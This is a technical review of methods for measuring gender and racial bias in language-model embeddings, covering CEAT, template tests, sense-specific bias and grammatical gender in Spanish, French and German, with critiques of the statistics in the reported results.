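Guo and Caliskan report significant effects in the stereotypical direction in 9 of 12 gender tests, 8 of 12 race tests and 13 of 16 tests that combined race and gender. ELMo had the largest effects overall and GPT-2 the smallest. They note that this ranking matches Ethayarajh's finding that context influences ELMo's vectors least and GPT-2's most. They suggest that the more a word's vector adapts to its sentence, the weaker its general stereotypical associations become.

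The first two rows give a reason to doubt that GPT-2 is the least biased model. Nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, so these tests check that the method works. GPT-2 barely passes the first and fails the second. Guo and Caliskan explain negative results by saying that some words appear more often in contexts that go against the stereotype. That cannot explain GPT-2's negative result, because when they ran every model on the same sentences, the instruments test gave 1.59 for ELMo and −0.21 for GPT-2. The difference must come from the models or the way CEAT uses their vectors, and a test that misses such an obvious association could also miss a social bias.

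The choice of sentences also affected the results. BERT's effect for career and family fell from 0.92 with its own sample to 0.41 with the sentences shared by all models. For science and arts, it changed from −0.07 to 0.17. Guo and Caliskan describe the differences between the two sampling methods as small, but the drop of 0.51 for career and family is larger than many of the biases in the table.

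### What averaging cancels

Averaging over 10,000 draws largely cancels differences that are unrelated to the groups. If one draw happens to use "Amy" as a subject and "John" as an object, another will have the reverse. The score therefore depends much less on any single sentence than a template score does.

This noise still affects the size of the score, because the difference between the averages in each draw is divided by the standard deviation of that draw's association scores. Suppose the average scores of two large target sets differ by 0.10 and the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives an effect size of 1.41. If random contexts add variation with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each word's score, the average difference is still 0.10, but the effect size falls to 0.82. Taking more draws doesn't reverse this fall, because the denominator is larger in every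 draw.

A model whose vectors vary more with context will therefore tend to score lower on CEAT even if its average associations are just as strong. This could explain at least part of the order from ELMo to GPT-2. One remedy is to average each word's vectors first, as Bommasani and colleagues did to obtain static embeddings, and compute a single effect size from the averages. But noise alone can't turn a positive association negative, so GPT-2's result for instruments and weapons must have another cause. A few dominant dimensions may be distorting the cosines, a known problem in such models.

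### What averaging keeps

Averaging does not remove a difference that goes with the group, just as more data would not bring the 1.3 in the "candidate" example closer to 0.5. CEAT is somewhat less exposed to this problem than a simple gap along an axis, because it compares four sets of words. If all vectors have length 1, the numerator of the effect size equals

(mean of X − mean of Y) · (mean of A − mean of B)

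A syntactic difference between the target groups therefore has its full influence only if the attribute sets differ in the same way. Suppose female names are grammatical objects 20 percentage points more often than male names, and family words 20 points more often than career words. If v is the average shift in a vector when its word is an object, this adds 0.2 × 0.2 × |v|² to the numerator. If v has length 0.5 and the association scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the effect size rises by about 0.2, however many sentences CEAT samples. If only the names differ in grammatical role, the numerator changes only to the extent that v overlaps with the difference between career and family words.

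Some of CEAT's word lists differ in grammar. In the test for Mexican American women, which gave ELMo its highest score for any social bias, the women's stereotypes include "cook" and "maids", while the men's are all adjectives, such as "rich", "tall" and "intelligent". The men's names include Frank, Jack and Josh, which are also ordinary words. Names also differ in frequency. When a model splits a word outside its vocabulary into pieces, CEAT uses the vector of the last piece. Husse and Spitz found that using the first piece or an average instead made no apparent difference, but the splitting itself could still have an effect.

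Topic is more likely than grammar to differ both between the two sets of target words and between the two sets of attribute words. On Reddit, women's names and words such as "wedding" might both be common in posts about relationships, which would bring their vectors closer together. This added similarity would be part of the bias if it reflected a general tendency to write about women in connection with family, but a confounder if it came from the mix of forums in the sample.

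A researcher can't tell from the between-sample variance why the effect size varies. In the worked example, the variance of 0.05 could come from grammatical role, topic, word sense or differences in the bias itself. The variance also omits any factor that has the same influence in every draw. Each draw changes the sentences for all the words at once, so a researcher can't trace the variance to a particular word. Guo and Caliskan did not label the occurrences by role or topic. With such labels, a researcher could compute CEAT separately for subjects and objects, or test whether the effect size depends on the roles in each draw.

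### Disagreement among the tests

Husse and Spitz applied the four methods to the same models and word lists. Their effect sizes for BERT show how much the method matters:

| Test | SEAT (sentence vector) | Word vector in templates | CEAT | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Race and pleasantness | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Gender and career / family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
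| Gender and occupations | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| African American women / European American men | −0.53 | 1.49 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Across the eight tests, SEAT's scores for BERT had a correlation of −0.44 with the scores from word vectors in the same templates, and 0.02 with CEAT's scores. The word-vector scores agreed better with CEAT's, with a correlation of 0.62. For ELMo, after the bug was fixed, all three methods agreed well, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.86. Eight tests is a small sample for a correlation, but individual scores differ enough between methods to change a study's conclusion.

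Small choices in the word lists also had large effects. Guo and Caliskan had shortened the attribute "fried-chicken" to "chicken". Husse and Spitz used the full term and say that keeping such compounds changed GPT-2's score for African American women from −0.19 to 0.48. The probability score was unstable too. Fuller word lists changed its result for race from 0.91 to 0.43, and rare words could produce probabilities too small for the computer to represent.

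In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) tested whether bland templates are interchangeable. They drew 20 random subsets of stereotypically male and female professions and scored each subset with BERT. If two templates measure the same bias, they should rank the subsets in much the same order. When the scores came from sentence vectors, many correlations between templates were weak and some were negative, even for templates with nearly the same words, such as "There is the ..." and "The ... is there". When they came from the vector of the inserted word, the correlations among the eight bland templates ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. This supports Tan and Celis's choice to use the word's vector, although 0.46 is low for templates that are supposed to add no meaning.

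Delobelle and colleagues concluded that the scores depend heavily on templates, seed words (the words chosen to represent each group or attribute) and the choice of embedding. They advised researchers to avoid embedding-based metrics and measure fairness in actual tasks. In their detailed advice, which is less strict, they recommend probability scores together with a measure like Tan and Celis's and tests on real tasks.

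Some of these criticisms have good replies. CEAT has no templates, so the criticism of templates does not apply to it directly, and Delobelle and colleagues did not test it. Husse and Spitz reproduced most of CEAT's published scores with only small differences. They also found that coding errors and shortened word lists caused much of the disagreement in the literature, and that results became more consistent once they accounted for these. Guo and Caliskan add that psychologists chose most of the words and have documented the same biases in people.

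These replies show that CEAT can be reproduced, but not that it isolates social bias. If female names and family words share a topic on Reddit, every replication that uses Reddit comments will include the effect of that topic. A useful next test would apply CEAT to several kinds of text, as Husse and Spitz suggest, and match the groups on grammatical role.

### Embedding scores and model behavior

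A measure that mixes several causes could still be useful if it predicted biased behavior. Kurita and colleagues found some early evidence that their probability score does. In a task where a model had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, the score had a rank correlation of 0.207 with the tendency to link "she" to nobody. A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation unexplained, though they describe the relationship as strong.

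Delobelle and colleagues compared embedding scores with bias in two tasks, predicting people's professions from their biographies and resolving pronouns, in five models. They saw "no tangible evidence" that bias in the embeddings was related to bias in the tasks, though Tan and Celis's measure was strongly correlated with bias in the biography task. The correlations with that task were mostly negative. They expected this because the task's score rises with bias, but embedding scores like Tan and Celis's also rise with bias, so a negative correlation would mean that models with higher embedding scores were fairer in the task, unless a step in the analysis reversed the sign.

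Debiasing studies that use CEAT as an internal measure include *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) and *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). The second paper suggests that redesigned internal measures could indicate bias in later tasks better than WEAT-type scores do.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes the overall evidence as mixed. Early studies, which mostly used static embeddings, found that reducing bias in embeddings often did not make later decisions fairer. Some studies of pretrained models found weak correlations between internal bias and behavior after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), while others found stronger correlations when models were adapted only by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier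 work may have found weak correlations because it measured internal bias and behavior with different metrics. Using the same metrics for both, it found that biases in pretrained models can carry over to tasks. This is evidence that bias persists, but it doesn't show that a cosine-based score predicts that bias.

Studies from 2026 have not closed this gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran WEAT on 40 job postings with two recent embedding models. Postings emphasizing traits such as assertiveness were closer to male words than postings emphasizing care for others, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. This agreed with biased behavior in a hiring experiment, but that experiment used different models, so the study treats the embedding result as indirect evidence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion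 in its title and cites an earlier comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no consistent correlation between internal and task-level bias across settings.

Anisotropy may be part of the reason. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) notes that anisotropy makes cosine-based tests less reliable and that some researchers instead project vectors onto a learned direction, such as one from unpleasant to pleasant.

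An internal bias that correlates only weakly with behavior may still be harmful. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B-IT mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with race. The model's decisions were equal across groups, but its internal vectors contained a racial bias. Shifting those vectors toward one group systematically changed the decisions, while shifting them in the opposite direction had little effect. An internal measure could therefore reveal a risk that a test of the decisions would miss. But the evidence for that risk came from changing the vectors and observing the decisions, which CEAT does not do.

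## "Nurse" as noun and verb, "black" as race and colour

CEAT samples a word's occurrences without separating its meanings. "Nurse" can be a job or the act of caring for someone, and "black" can describe a person's race or the colour of a dress. If a stereotype attaches to only one meaning, a score that pools the meanings depends on how often each one occurs. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) introduces a test that scores each meaning separately.

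### What averaging over senses does

Suppose the noun "engineer" has a coordinate of 0.4 toward "he" on some gender direction, and the verb "engineer" has a coordinate of 0. If half of the word's occurrences are verbs, its average is 0.2, which understates the noun's bias. If the verb's coordinate were −0.4, the average would be 0 and would show no bias.

Averaging can also make two equally stereotyped jobs appear to differ in bias. If "carpenter" has the same 0.4 as a noun but hardly ever occurs as a verb, it will look twice as biased as "engineer".

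Whether to remove this effect depends on its cause, as with grammatical role in the "candidate" example. If people tend to write that women nurse children and men engineer bridges, the mix of senses is part of the stereotype, and splitting by sense discards that part.

### The sentence pairs

The Sense-Sensitive Social Bias dataset (SSSB) consists of sentences from templates. Each test case pairs a sentence labeled stereotypical with one labeled anti-stereotypical.

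| Category | Words | Examples | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | engineer, carpenter, guide, mentor, judge, nurse | "He/She is a talented engineer"; "He/She used novel material to engineer the bridge" | 324 |
| Race or colour | black | "Black people are arrogant/friendly"; "The black dress is ugly/elegant" | 733 |
| Nationality or language | Japanese, Arabic, Polish and 13 others | "Japanese people are stupid/nice"; "Japanese language is difficult/easy to understand" | 2,304 |

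The two sentences in each occupation pair differ only in gender. In sentences that use the occupation word as a noun, the male version counts as the stereotype when the adjective is pleasant, and the female version does when it is unpleasant.

In the other two categories, the group stays the same and the adjective changes. A model that prefers "arrogant" to "friendly" after "Black people are" counts as biased, even if it would have the same preference after "White people are". The pairs about dresses can't replace this missing comparison, because people and dresses are described with different adjectives.

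The number of test cases also overstates the evidence. The dataset's page, *bias sense*, lists 1,300 examples, including 528 for nationality and language. That is 33 for each of the 16 words, which matches the 18 pleasant and 15 unpleasant words Zhou and colleagues report for this category. The examples on the page therefore seem to be single sentences, while the test cases in the article are pairs. If so, the 733 test cases for "black" reuse the same 71 sentences many times.

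### Scoring a pair with AUL

To score BERT on these pairs, Zhou and colleagues used All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), a measure from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*. BERT reads the complete sentence S, with no word hidden, and assigns a probability to each of its words. The sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

PLL(S) = (1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | S)

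where n is the number of words or word pieces. The bias score is

AUL = 100 × (share of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence has the higher PLL) − 50

It runs from −50 to 50, and 0 means no overall preference.

For BERT-base, "He is a strong nurse" has a PLL of −0.45 and "She is a strong nurse" has −0.67, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 51% per word. "Strong" is a pleasant attribute, so the male version counts as the stereotype. This label is debatable, since the best-known stereotype about nurses is that they are women. Because the male version has the higher PLL, the pair adds one case to the stereotypical side, regardless of the size of the margin.

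Kaneko and Bollegala left the words visible for two reasons. First, BERT predicts hidden words poorly. On StereoSet, a collection of sentences with a gap for a stereotypical or anti-stereotypical word, it predicted one of the two expected words only 2.2% of the time, but recovered 92.2% of words when they were visible. Second, scores based on hidden words tend to favor groups whose names are common in the training text. BERT does not simply copy the visible words, since its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.6% when they shuffled the words of sentences from another benchmark.

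Still, a word can be easy to recover without being likely. BERT-base gives "He made milk himself to nurse the crying baby" a PLL of −0.14, and −0.77 with "she" instead of "he", a gap nearly three times that of the "strong nurse" pair. It is hard to believe that the first sentence is more plausible under BERT.

AUL measures a preference between sentences. It averages over every word in a sentence and compares no vectors, so it also can't locate a bias in the vector for "nurse". The tests on static sense embeddings compare vectors using cosines.

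### Static sense embeddings

A static sense embedding is a single vector for each meaning of a word. *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2019) introduced LMMS, one of the two sets that Zhou and colleagues tested. Loureiro and Jorge took text annotated with WordNet senses and averaged BERT's vectors for the occurrences of each sense. They had already noticed that gender bias could differ between senses, for instance between "doctor" as a medic and as the holder of a PhD.

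Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between each sense vector and a bias direction. For occupations, the direction was the average difference between male and female words such as "he" and "she". For the other categories, they derived it from pairs such as "ugly" and "beautiful". As a baseline, they averaged the vectors of all of a word's senses.

| | LMMS, sense | LMMS, word average | ARES, sense | ARES, word average |
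|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations as nouns | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Occupations as verbs | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| "Black" as race | 4.64 | 5.36 | 5.67 | 5.40 |
| "Black" as colour | 1.64 | 5.36 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Nationality | 7.01 | 7.78 | 5.75 | 6.94 |
| Language | 8.23 | 7.78 | 7.38 | 6.94 |

Scores above 1 can't be single cosines, so only comparisons within a category are safe.

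As expected, the occupation words showed more gender bias as nouns, which name the job, than as verbs, which name the action. In LMMS, every noun leaned male except "nurse", which leaned strongly female. But the difference between nouns and verbs may be because the verb vectors are worse. The annotated text covered only 16% of WordNet's senses, and Loureiro and Jorge filled in the rest by averaging related senses or whole categories, which could weaken a gender association. When they matched words in test sentences to the nearest of all the sense vectors, 97% of nouns matched a noun sense but only 71% of verbs matched a verb sense.

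"Black" also scores higher as a race than as a colour, by a wide margin in LMMS and a small one in ARES. The word's LMMS average, 5.36, is higher than the score for either sense, probably because it gives equal weight to all the word's senses in WordNet, including "evil" and "hopeless". If so, part of the apparent racial bias in the average comes from phrases like "black deeds".

The language sense scores higher than the nationality sense in both sets of vectors, contrary to expectations. Zhou and colleagues call the difference slight and point out that the two meanings are close. In ARES, however, the difference is 1.63, about twice that between race and colour. The language vectors may share a component along the pleasantness axis that is unrelated to any one nationality. Comparing the 16 words with each other within each sense would remove any such component.

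Zhou and colleagues also adapted WEAT to compare any two words by their most similar pair of senses. In LMMS, the effect size for math and art rose from 1.52 with word averages to 1.83 with senses, and for flowers and insects it rose from 1.63 to 2.00. They conclude, plausibly, that tests on whole words can miss bias in individual senses, but picking the maximum over many pairs could itself raise the scores. On a second benchmark, which compares gender associations with those in a network of human word associations, the sense vectors scored lower than the word averages (0.41 against 0.53).

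### BERT and SenseBERT

Scoring the sentences with AUL gives less orderly results for the same categories. SenseBERT is a version of BERT also trained to predict WordNet's broad sense categories.

| AUL | BERT-base | BERT-large | SenseBERT-base | SenseBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations as nouns | 10.42 | 3.13 | 14.06 | 3.13 |
| Occupations as verbs | 12.89 | 0.22 | −3.74 | −15.44 |
| "Black" as race | 10.19 | −17.59 | 14.81 | 0.00 |
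| "Black" as colour | −6.64 | −8.88 | −2.96 | 9.84 |
| Nationality | 5.79 | 4.28 | 15.34 | 8.10 |
| Language | −0.17 | 6.25 | −2.95 | −3.82 |

In BERT-base, the verbs score higher than the nouns, contrary to the pattern in the static vectors. In BERT-large, the nouns score slightly higher. The differences are 2.5 and 2.9 points, too small to mean much. With one noun template, six occupations and 32 adjectives, there should be 192 noun pairs, which leaves 132 verb pairs. Even if all the pairs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points. The pairs share words and templates, so the real uncertainty is larger.

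Race scores higher than colour in BERT-base, but in BERT-large it scores −17.59, a clear preference for the pleasant sentences about Black people. A difference of almost 28 points between two sizes of the same model is hard to explain by a difference in stereotypes, and four templates with ten adjectives do little to limit the effect of quirks of wording.

SenseBERT shows the expected gap between nouns and verbs, at about 18 points in both model sizes, but its PLL values are strange. "He is a strong nurse" gets −15.71, while a uniform distribution over 30,000 items, about the size of BERT's vocabulary, would give −10.3. SenseBERT therefore assigned words that were visible in its input a lower typical probability than uniform guessing would, which suggests a problem with its predictions or with how the test extracted them.

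Zhou and colleagues also observe that contextualized models score higher than static vectors, but a percentage of sentence pairs and a cosine aren't on the same scale.

### What else changes with the sense

Splitting by sense removes one confounder, since a word's score no longer depends on how often it is a noun or a verb. But the noun and verb sentences also differ in other ways. In "She is a talented engineer", the word follows "is" and an adjective that judges the person. In "She used novel material to engineer the bridge", the word takes an object and nothing judges the person. The noun pairs thus mostly test which gender the model associates with being good at the job, while the verb pairs test which gender it associates with performing the action.

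Some of the verb sentences are also unnatural. One, "As a mother of five, she carefully nurse all of her children", has a grammatical error, and its male version changes two words besides "she". In the sentence about making milk, a preference for "she" would reflect biology more than a stereotype, yet the dataset labels the "she" version stereotypical.

A tighter test would use similarly worded sentences, such as "She worked as a nurse for the patients" and "She worked to nurse the patients", with the same adjectives or none. It could also include words with no gender stereotype as either noun or verb. Any difference between those words' noun and verb scores would estimate the effect of grammar alone, and a researcher could subtract it from the difference for "nurse".

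### Later tests that separate senses

Vector positions can be compared by sense in contextualized models too. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) put "black" and "white" into example sentences for each sense and used BERT's vectors to build two scales, one for ethnicity and one for colour. Words such as "coal" and "milk" were neutral on the ethnicity scale but not on the colour scale. This was an illustration with hand-picked words, but placing traits such as "arrogant" on both scales would test for bias.

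Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, applied a similar method to twelve models, including Llama 3. They built axes for warmth and competence from words in example sentences. A language model wrote each sentence to fit the word's dictionary definition, without names or gendered pronouns. The researchers placed 100 female and 100 male names on the axes, and most models put female names closer to warmth and male names closer to competence. The example sentences control the senses of the words that define the axes, but not those of the names, which appeared in bland templates such as "This is Mary".

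Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct successor to the test of "black" in *Aligned but Blind*. They asked Llama 3 70B to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Random matching would link "black" to the negative word 50% of the time. The base model did so in 64.1% of cases, and the aligned version, which had further training to behave acceptably, did so in 91.4%. When they stated in the prompt that the words were colours, the aligned model's rate was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they replaced the two words with names associated with race, its rate fell to 38.5%.

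Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B to test which sense of "black" and "white" the model represented. They copied its internal vectors for the two words into a question asking whether a placeholder referred to race or colour, and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Their score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race". In the aligned model, the score was 0.188 for ambiguous prompts, 0.189 for prompts about colours and −0.345 for names. In the base model, all three scores were close to zero. The aligned model thus seems to treat the ambiguous words as colours.

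That makes the 91.4% figure hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. If bias requires an association with a social group, a link between the colour black and revolvers isn't biased by itself, though it could still harm people if a system applies that link to them.

When Sun and colleagues replaced the vectors for "black" and "white" with racial-sense vectors from a prompt about race, the smaller aligned model's rate of negative matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The racial sense therefore produced less bias in this model, whereas Zhou and colleagues expected it to produce more. The drop probably occurred because alignment training had taught the model to avoid stereotypes when race is clearly the subject.

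## Grammatical gender and social gender in Spanish and French

In languages such as Spanish and French, nouns have a grammatical gender, a noun class that governs agreement. A noun normally keeps the same gender in every sentence, so researchers can't isolate the effect of gender by sorting the noun's occurrences, as they can to separate "nurse" the noun from "nurse" the verb. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) and "mujer" (woman) are both always feminine, so a bias test designed for English may find an association between tables and women.

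### How agreement makes "table" look feminine

In Spanish, articles and adjectives change form to match the noun's gender. A white table is "una mesa blanca", while a white plate is "un plato blanco". "Una", "la" and "blanca" therefore appear near both "mesa" and "mujer" (woman), while "un", "el" and "blanco" appear near both "plato" and "hombre" (man). Static embeddings are learned from a word's neighbors, so nouns of the same gender end up with more similar vectors even if their meanings are unrelated.

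Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured the effect of grammatical gender on word2vec vectors for Italian and German nouns. On the Italian line from "lei" (she) to "lui" (he), the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) has a coordinate of −0.079 and the masculine noun "secolo" (century) has 0.073. On the corresponding English line, "nurse" has −0.10 and "manager" has 0.06, so by this measure the word "zuppa" is almost as feminine in Italian as "nurse" is in English.

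A broader test compared the average cosine similarity of inanimate nouns that share a gender with that of nouns that don't, using 529 pairs. It made the same comparison for the English translations to see how much of the difference comes from meaning alone.

| | Same gender | Different gender | Gap | Gap in the English translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
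| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 | 0.043 |

The English gap for the German pairs is fairly large, so nouns that share a gender in German were also somewhat closer in meaning. After subtracting the English gaps, the part due to grammatical gender is 0.048 in Italian and 0.033 in German.

Gonen and colleagues then tried to remove this part by projecting out a gender direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English stereotypes. This set every inanimate noun's coordinate along that direction to zero, but the Italian gap fell only from 0.057 to 0.049, one sixth of the way to the English level. Agreement evidently shifts the vectors in other directions too.

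Changing the training text worked much better. Replacing the words around each noun, but not the noun itself, with their feminine forms closed the gap by 92% in Italian, and replacing them with their dictionary forms closed it completely in German. Simpler versions had closed it by only 35% in Italian and 12% in German, because traces of gender remained in the text. For example, German "eine" is usually feminine, but the software also listed a rare masculine reading, so it left the word alone when converting everything to masculine. The method also requires retraining the embeddings, which takes little compute for word2vec but a lot for a large language model.

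### Two gender directions

Words for people pose a different problem. "Enfermera" means a female nurse, so its closeness to "woman" is not a bias, just as it isn't for "mother". To address this, *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019, a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied word senses) estimates two directions in Spanish and French fastText vectors.

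The semantic gender direction came from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre", using Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. The grammatical direction came from applying linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. LDA finds the direction that puts the averages of two groups far apart relative to the scatter within each group. It predicted the gender of unseen nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

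The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlapped. If p is the semantic direction and g the grammatical one, both of length 1, then removing the overlap gives

s = p − (p · g)g

The subtracted part accounts for 15% of the squared length of p, and the cosine between s and p is still 0.92. The formula may also remove some factual gender, because the noun lists included words such as "woman" along with "water" and "table". Using only inanimate nouns would avoid this.

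In a plot of selected Spanish words, most inanimate nouns lay near zero along s. The two forms of each occupation lay on opposite sides, with the feminine form farther from zero than the masculine one. Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the bias. For an occupation with masculine form m and feminine form f, their measure is

bias = | |a(m)| − |a(f)| |

where a(m) and a(f) are WEAT association scores with words for men and women.

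Splitting each score into two parts shows why this helps. Suppose "enfermero" (male nurse) scores 0.1 and "enfermera" (female nurse) scores −0.5, with positive numbers meaning men. The midpoint is −0.2, and each form is 0.3 away from it. The −0.2 is a lean toward women that both forms share, while the 0.3 contains their grammatical and factual gender. The 0.3 cancels as long as the forms are on opposite sides of zero, so the measure gives |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.4, twice the size of the shared lean.

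The cancellation requires masculine and feminine endings to shift a word by equal amounts. If feminine endings always shift it more, all occupations will appear to lean toward women, as they do in the plot. Comparing occupations with one another removes such a constant offset. Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 between the signed scores for occupations in Spanish and those for the same occupations in English. "Nurse" leaned toward women and "mathematician" toward men in both languages.

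To reduce the bias, they moved the masculine and feminine forms of each occupation until both were equally far from zero along s. A score summed over the Spanish occupations fell from 3.69 to 0.31, but the procedure nearly guarantees this. Translation is a more independent test. They used vector arithmetic to translate an English occupation into the Spanish form that agrees with a given adjective, and scored the correct answer by the reciprocal of its rank, so a score of 1 means it ranked first. Masculine forms averaged 0.69 and feminine forms 0.21. The best method, which also debiased the English vectors, left much of the gap, with averages of 0.64 and 0.35.

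### Removing grammatical gender repeatedly

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) also found that removing one direction did not fully remove grammatical gender. After filtering out animate nouns, they trained a linear classifier on 6,000 nouns in each of five languages, and it identified grammatical gender with over 96% accuracy. After they projected out the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 75% on average. They repeated the procedure until accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

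They ran WEAT before and after the removal. One test compared science and humanities words by their association with men and women, and another compared career and family words by their association with boys' and girls' names. A third compared masculine and feminine inanimate nouns, using pairs with similar meanings, such as the Italian words for "atom" and "molecule". If the removal worked perfectly, the effect in this third test should be near zero.

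| | Science / humanities | Career / family | Masculine / feminine nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 | 1.82 → 0.40 |
| German | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 1.55 → 0.30 |
| Italian | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 1.79 → 0.58 |
| Polish | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 | 1.85 → 1.34 |
| Spanish | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 | 1.83 → 1.23 |

Removing grammatical gender moved all ten social bias scores toward the stereotype, by 0.24 on average, so grammar had apparently masked part of the bias. For science, this is partly because the humanities lists contained more masculine nouns than the science lists, and agreement pulled the humanities toward men. Lists with the opposite imbalance would have exaggerated the stereotype, and removing grammatical gender would then have lowered the scores. Grammatical gender is thus a confounder, like grammatical role in the "candidate"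 example, and a researcher could also control for it by choosing lists with equal shares of masculine and feminine nouns.

The corrected science scores are weaker evidence than the career scores. Only the German score is statistically significant, and the Spanish and Polish scores are near zero. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that the near-zero scores may partly reflect reality, since women made up 47% of scientists and engineers in Spain and 46% in Poland in 2021.

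The removal may also have been incomplete. In Spanish, masculine and feminine nouns still differed with an effect size of 1.23. If the association scores are roughly normally distributed, a simple threshold on them would identify a noun's gender about 78% of the time, yet the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 50%. Either the test nouns were unusual or the classifier no longer detected a remaining difference.

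This also affects the study's most striking example, "fuerza" (strength), which is grammatically feminine but stereotypically masculine. Its association with women fell from 1.0 to −0.01, and no masculine stereotype appeared. But if some effect of the feminine grammar remained, it could be offsetting a masculine stereotype of the same size.

### German job titles in BERT

Grammatical gender can also affect tests that use a model's predictions instead of its vectors. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) applied the probability score of Kurita and colleagues to an English and a German BERT. To compute the score, they divided the probability of a hidden person word, such as "mother" or "son", when the job is shown by its probability when the job is also hidden, then took the logarithm. They used US statistics to choose 20 jobs held mostly by women, 20 held mostly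 by men and 20 that were balanced, and combined these with 18 person words in five sentence templates.

| Jobs held mostly by | English, words for women | English, words for men | German, words for women | German, words for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Both about equally | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |

The English scores follow the stereotypes. In German, the type of job hardly matters, and every score is high. German job titles have masculine and feminine forms, and the templates used the form that matched the person. When a sentence describes someone's relative as "die Feuerwehrfrau" (the female firefighter), the title indicates that the hidden word refers to a woman. A score of 2.1 corresponds to an eightfold increase in probability. The probability of words for men increases less, about fourfold, probably because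 the masculine form is also the default and so reveals less about the person.

In English, the score for women minus the score for men is 1.18 for women's jobs and −0.99 for men's jobs, a gap of 2.17. In German, the two differences are nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.68, because the scores mostly reflect grammatical agreement. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the German scores do not capture social bias. The German model may still be biased, but once the job title shows the person's gender, a stereotype can have little effect on the score. A better test would name the work without a gendered job title, as in "arbeitet in der Pflege" (works in nursing).

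### Spanish and French contextualized embeddings

In June 2026, researchers extended the direction-based approach to contextualized embeddings in Spanish and French. They used about 6,000 inanimate nouns per language and four encoders: BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R for both. They took the vectors from the last layer, with the nouns appearing in templates and in Wikipedia sentences.

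The researchers estimated the grammatical direction in three ways. The centroid method takes the difference between the average vectors of the masculine and feminine nouns. The alternatives were LDA and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. They then projected out the direction and compared two gaps before and after. One was the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns, which should disappear. The other was the gap between the masculine and feminine forms of occupations, which should largely remain because it includes the person's gender. The scores are

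noun reduction R = 1 − (noun gap after / noun gap before)

occupation preservation P = occupation gap after / occupation gap before

harmonic score = 2RP / (R + P)

The harmonic score is low if either R or P is low. Averaged over languages, models and types of sentence, the results were:

| Direction | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
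| SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

The interpretation of these scores depends on the axis along which the gaps are measured, and the published description of that axis is inconsistent. It describes measuring the vectors again along the direction just removed, but removing a direction makes every vector's coordinate along it zero. All three methods would then have a noun reduction of 1, an occupation preservation of 0 and a harmonic score of 0. The reported scores are far from these values, so the gaps must be measured along a different axis. The noun score is defined using the semantic gender direction, which is consistent with the reported scores.

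Even on that axis, the centroid method has a built-in advantage. Let Δ be the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors, and let d be Δ divided by its length. After the projection, the difference between the averages is

Δ − (Δ · d)d = 0

The two groups now have the same average, so the gap between their averages is zero along every axis, including the semantic one. R would therefore be 1 on the nouns used to compute the direction, whatever the language model had learned. The researchers tested on held-out nouns, so the plain centroid method gives an R below 1 mainly because averages differ slightly between samples.

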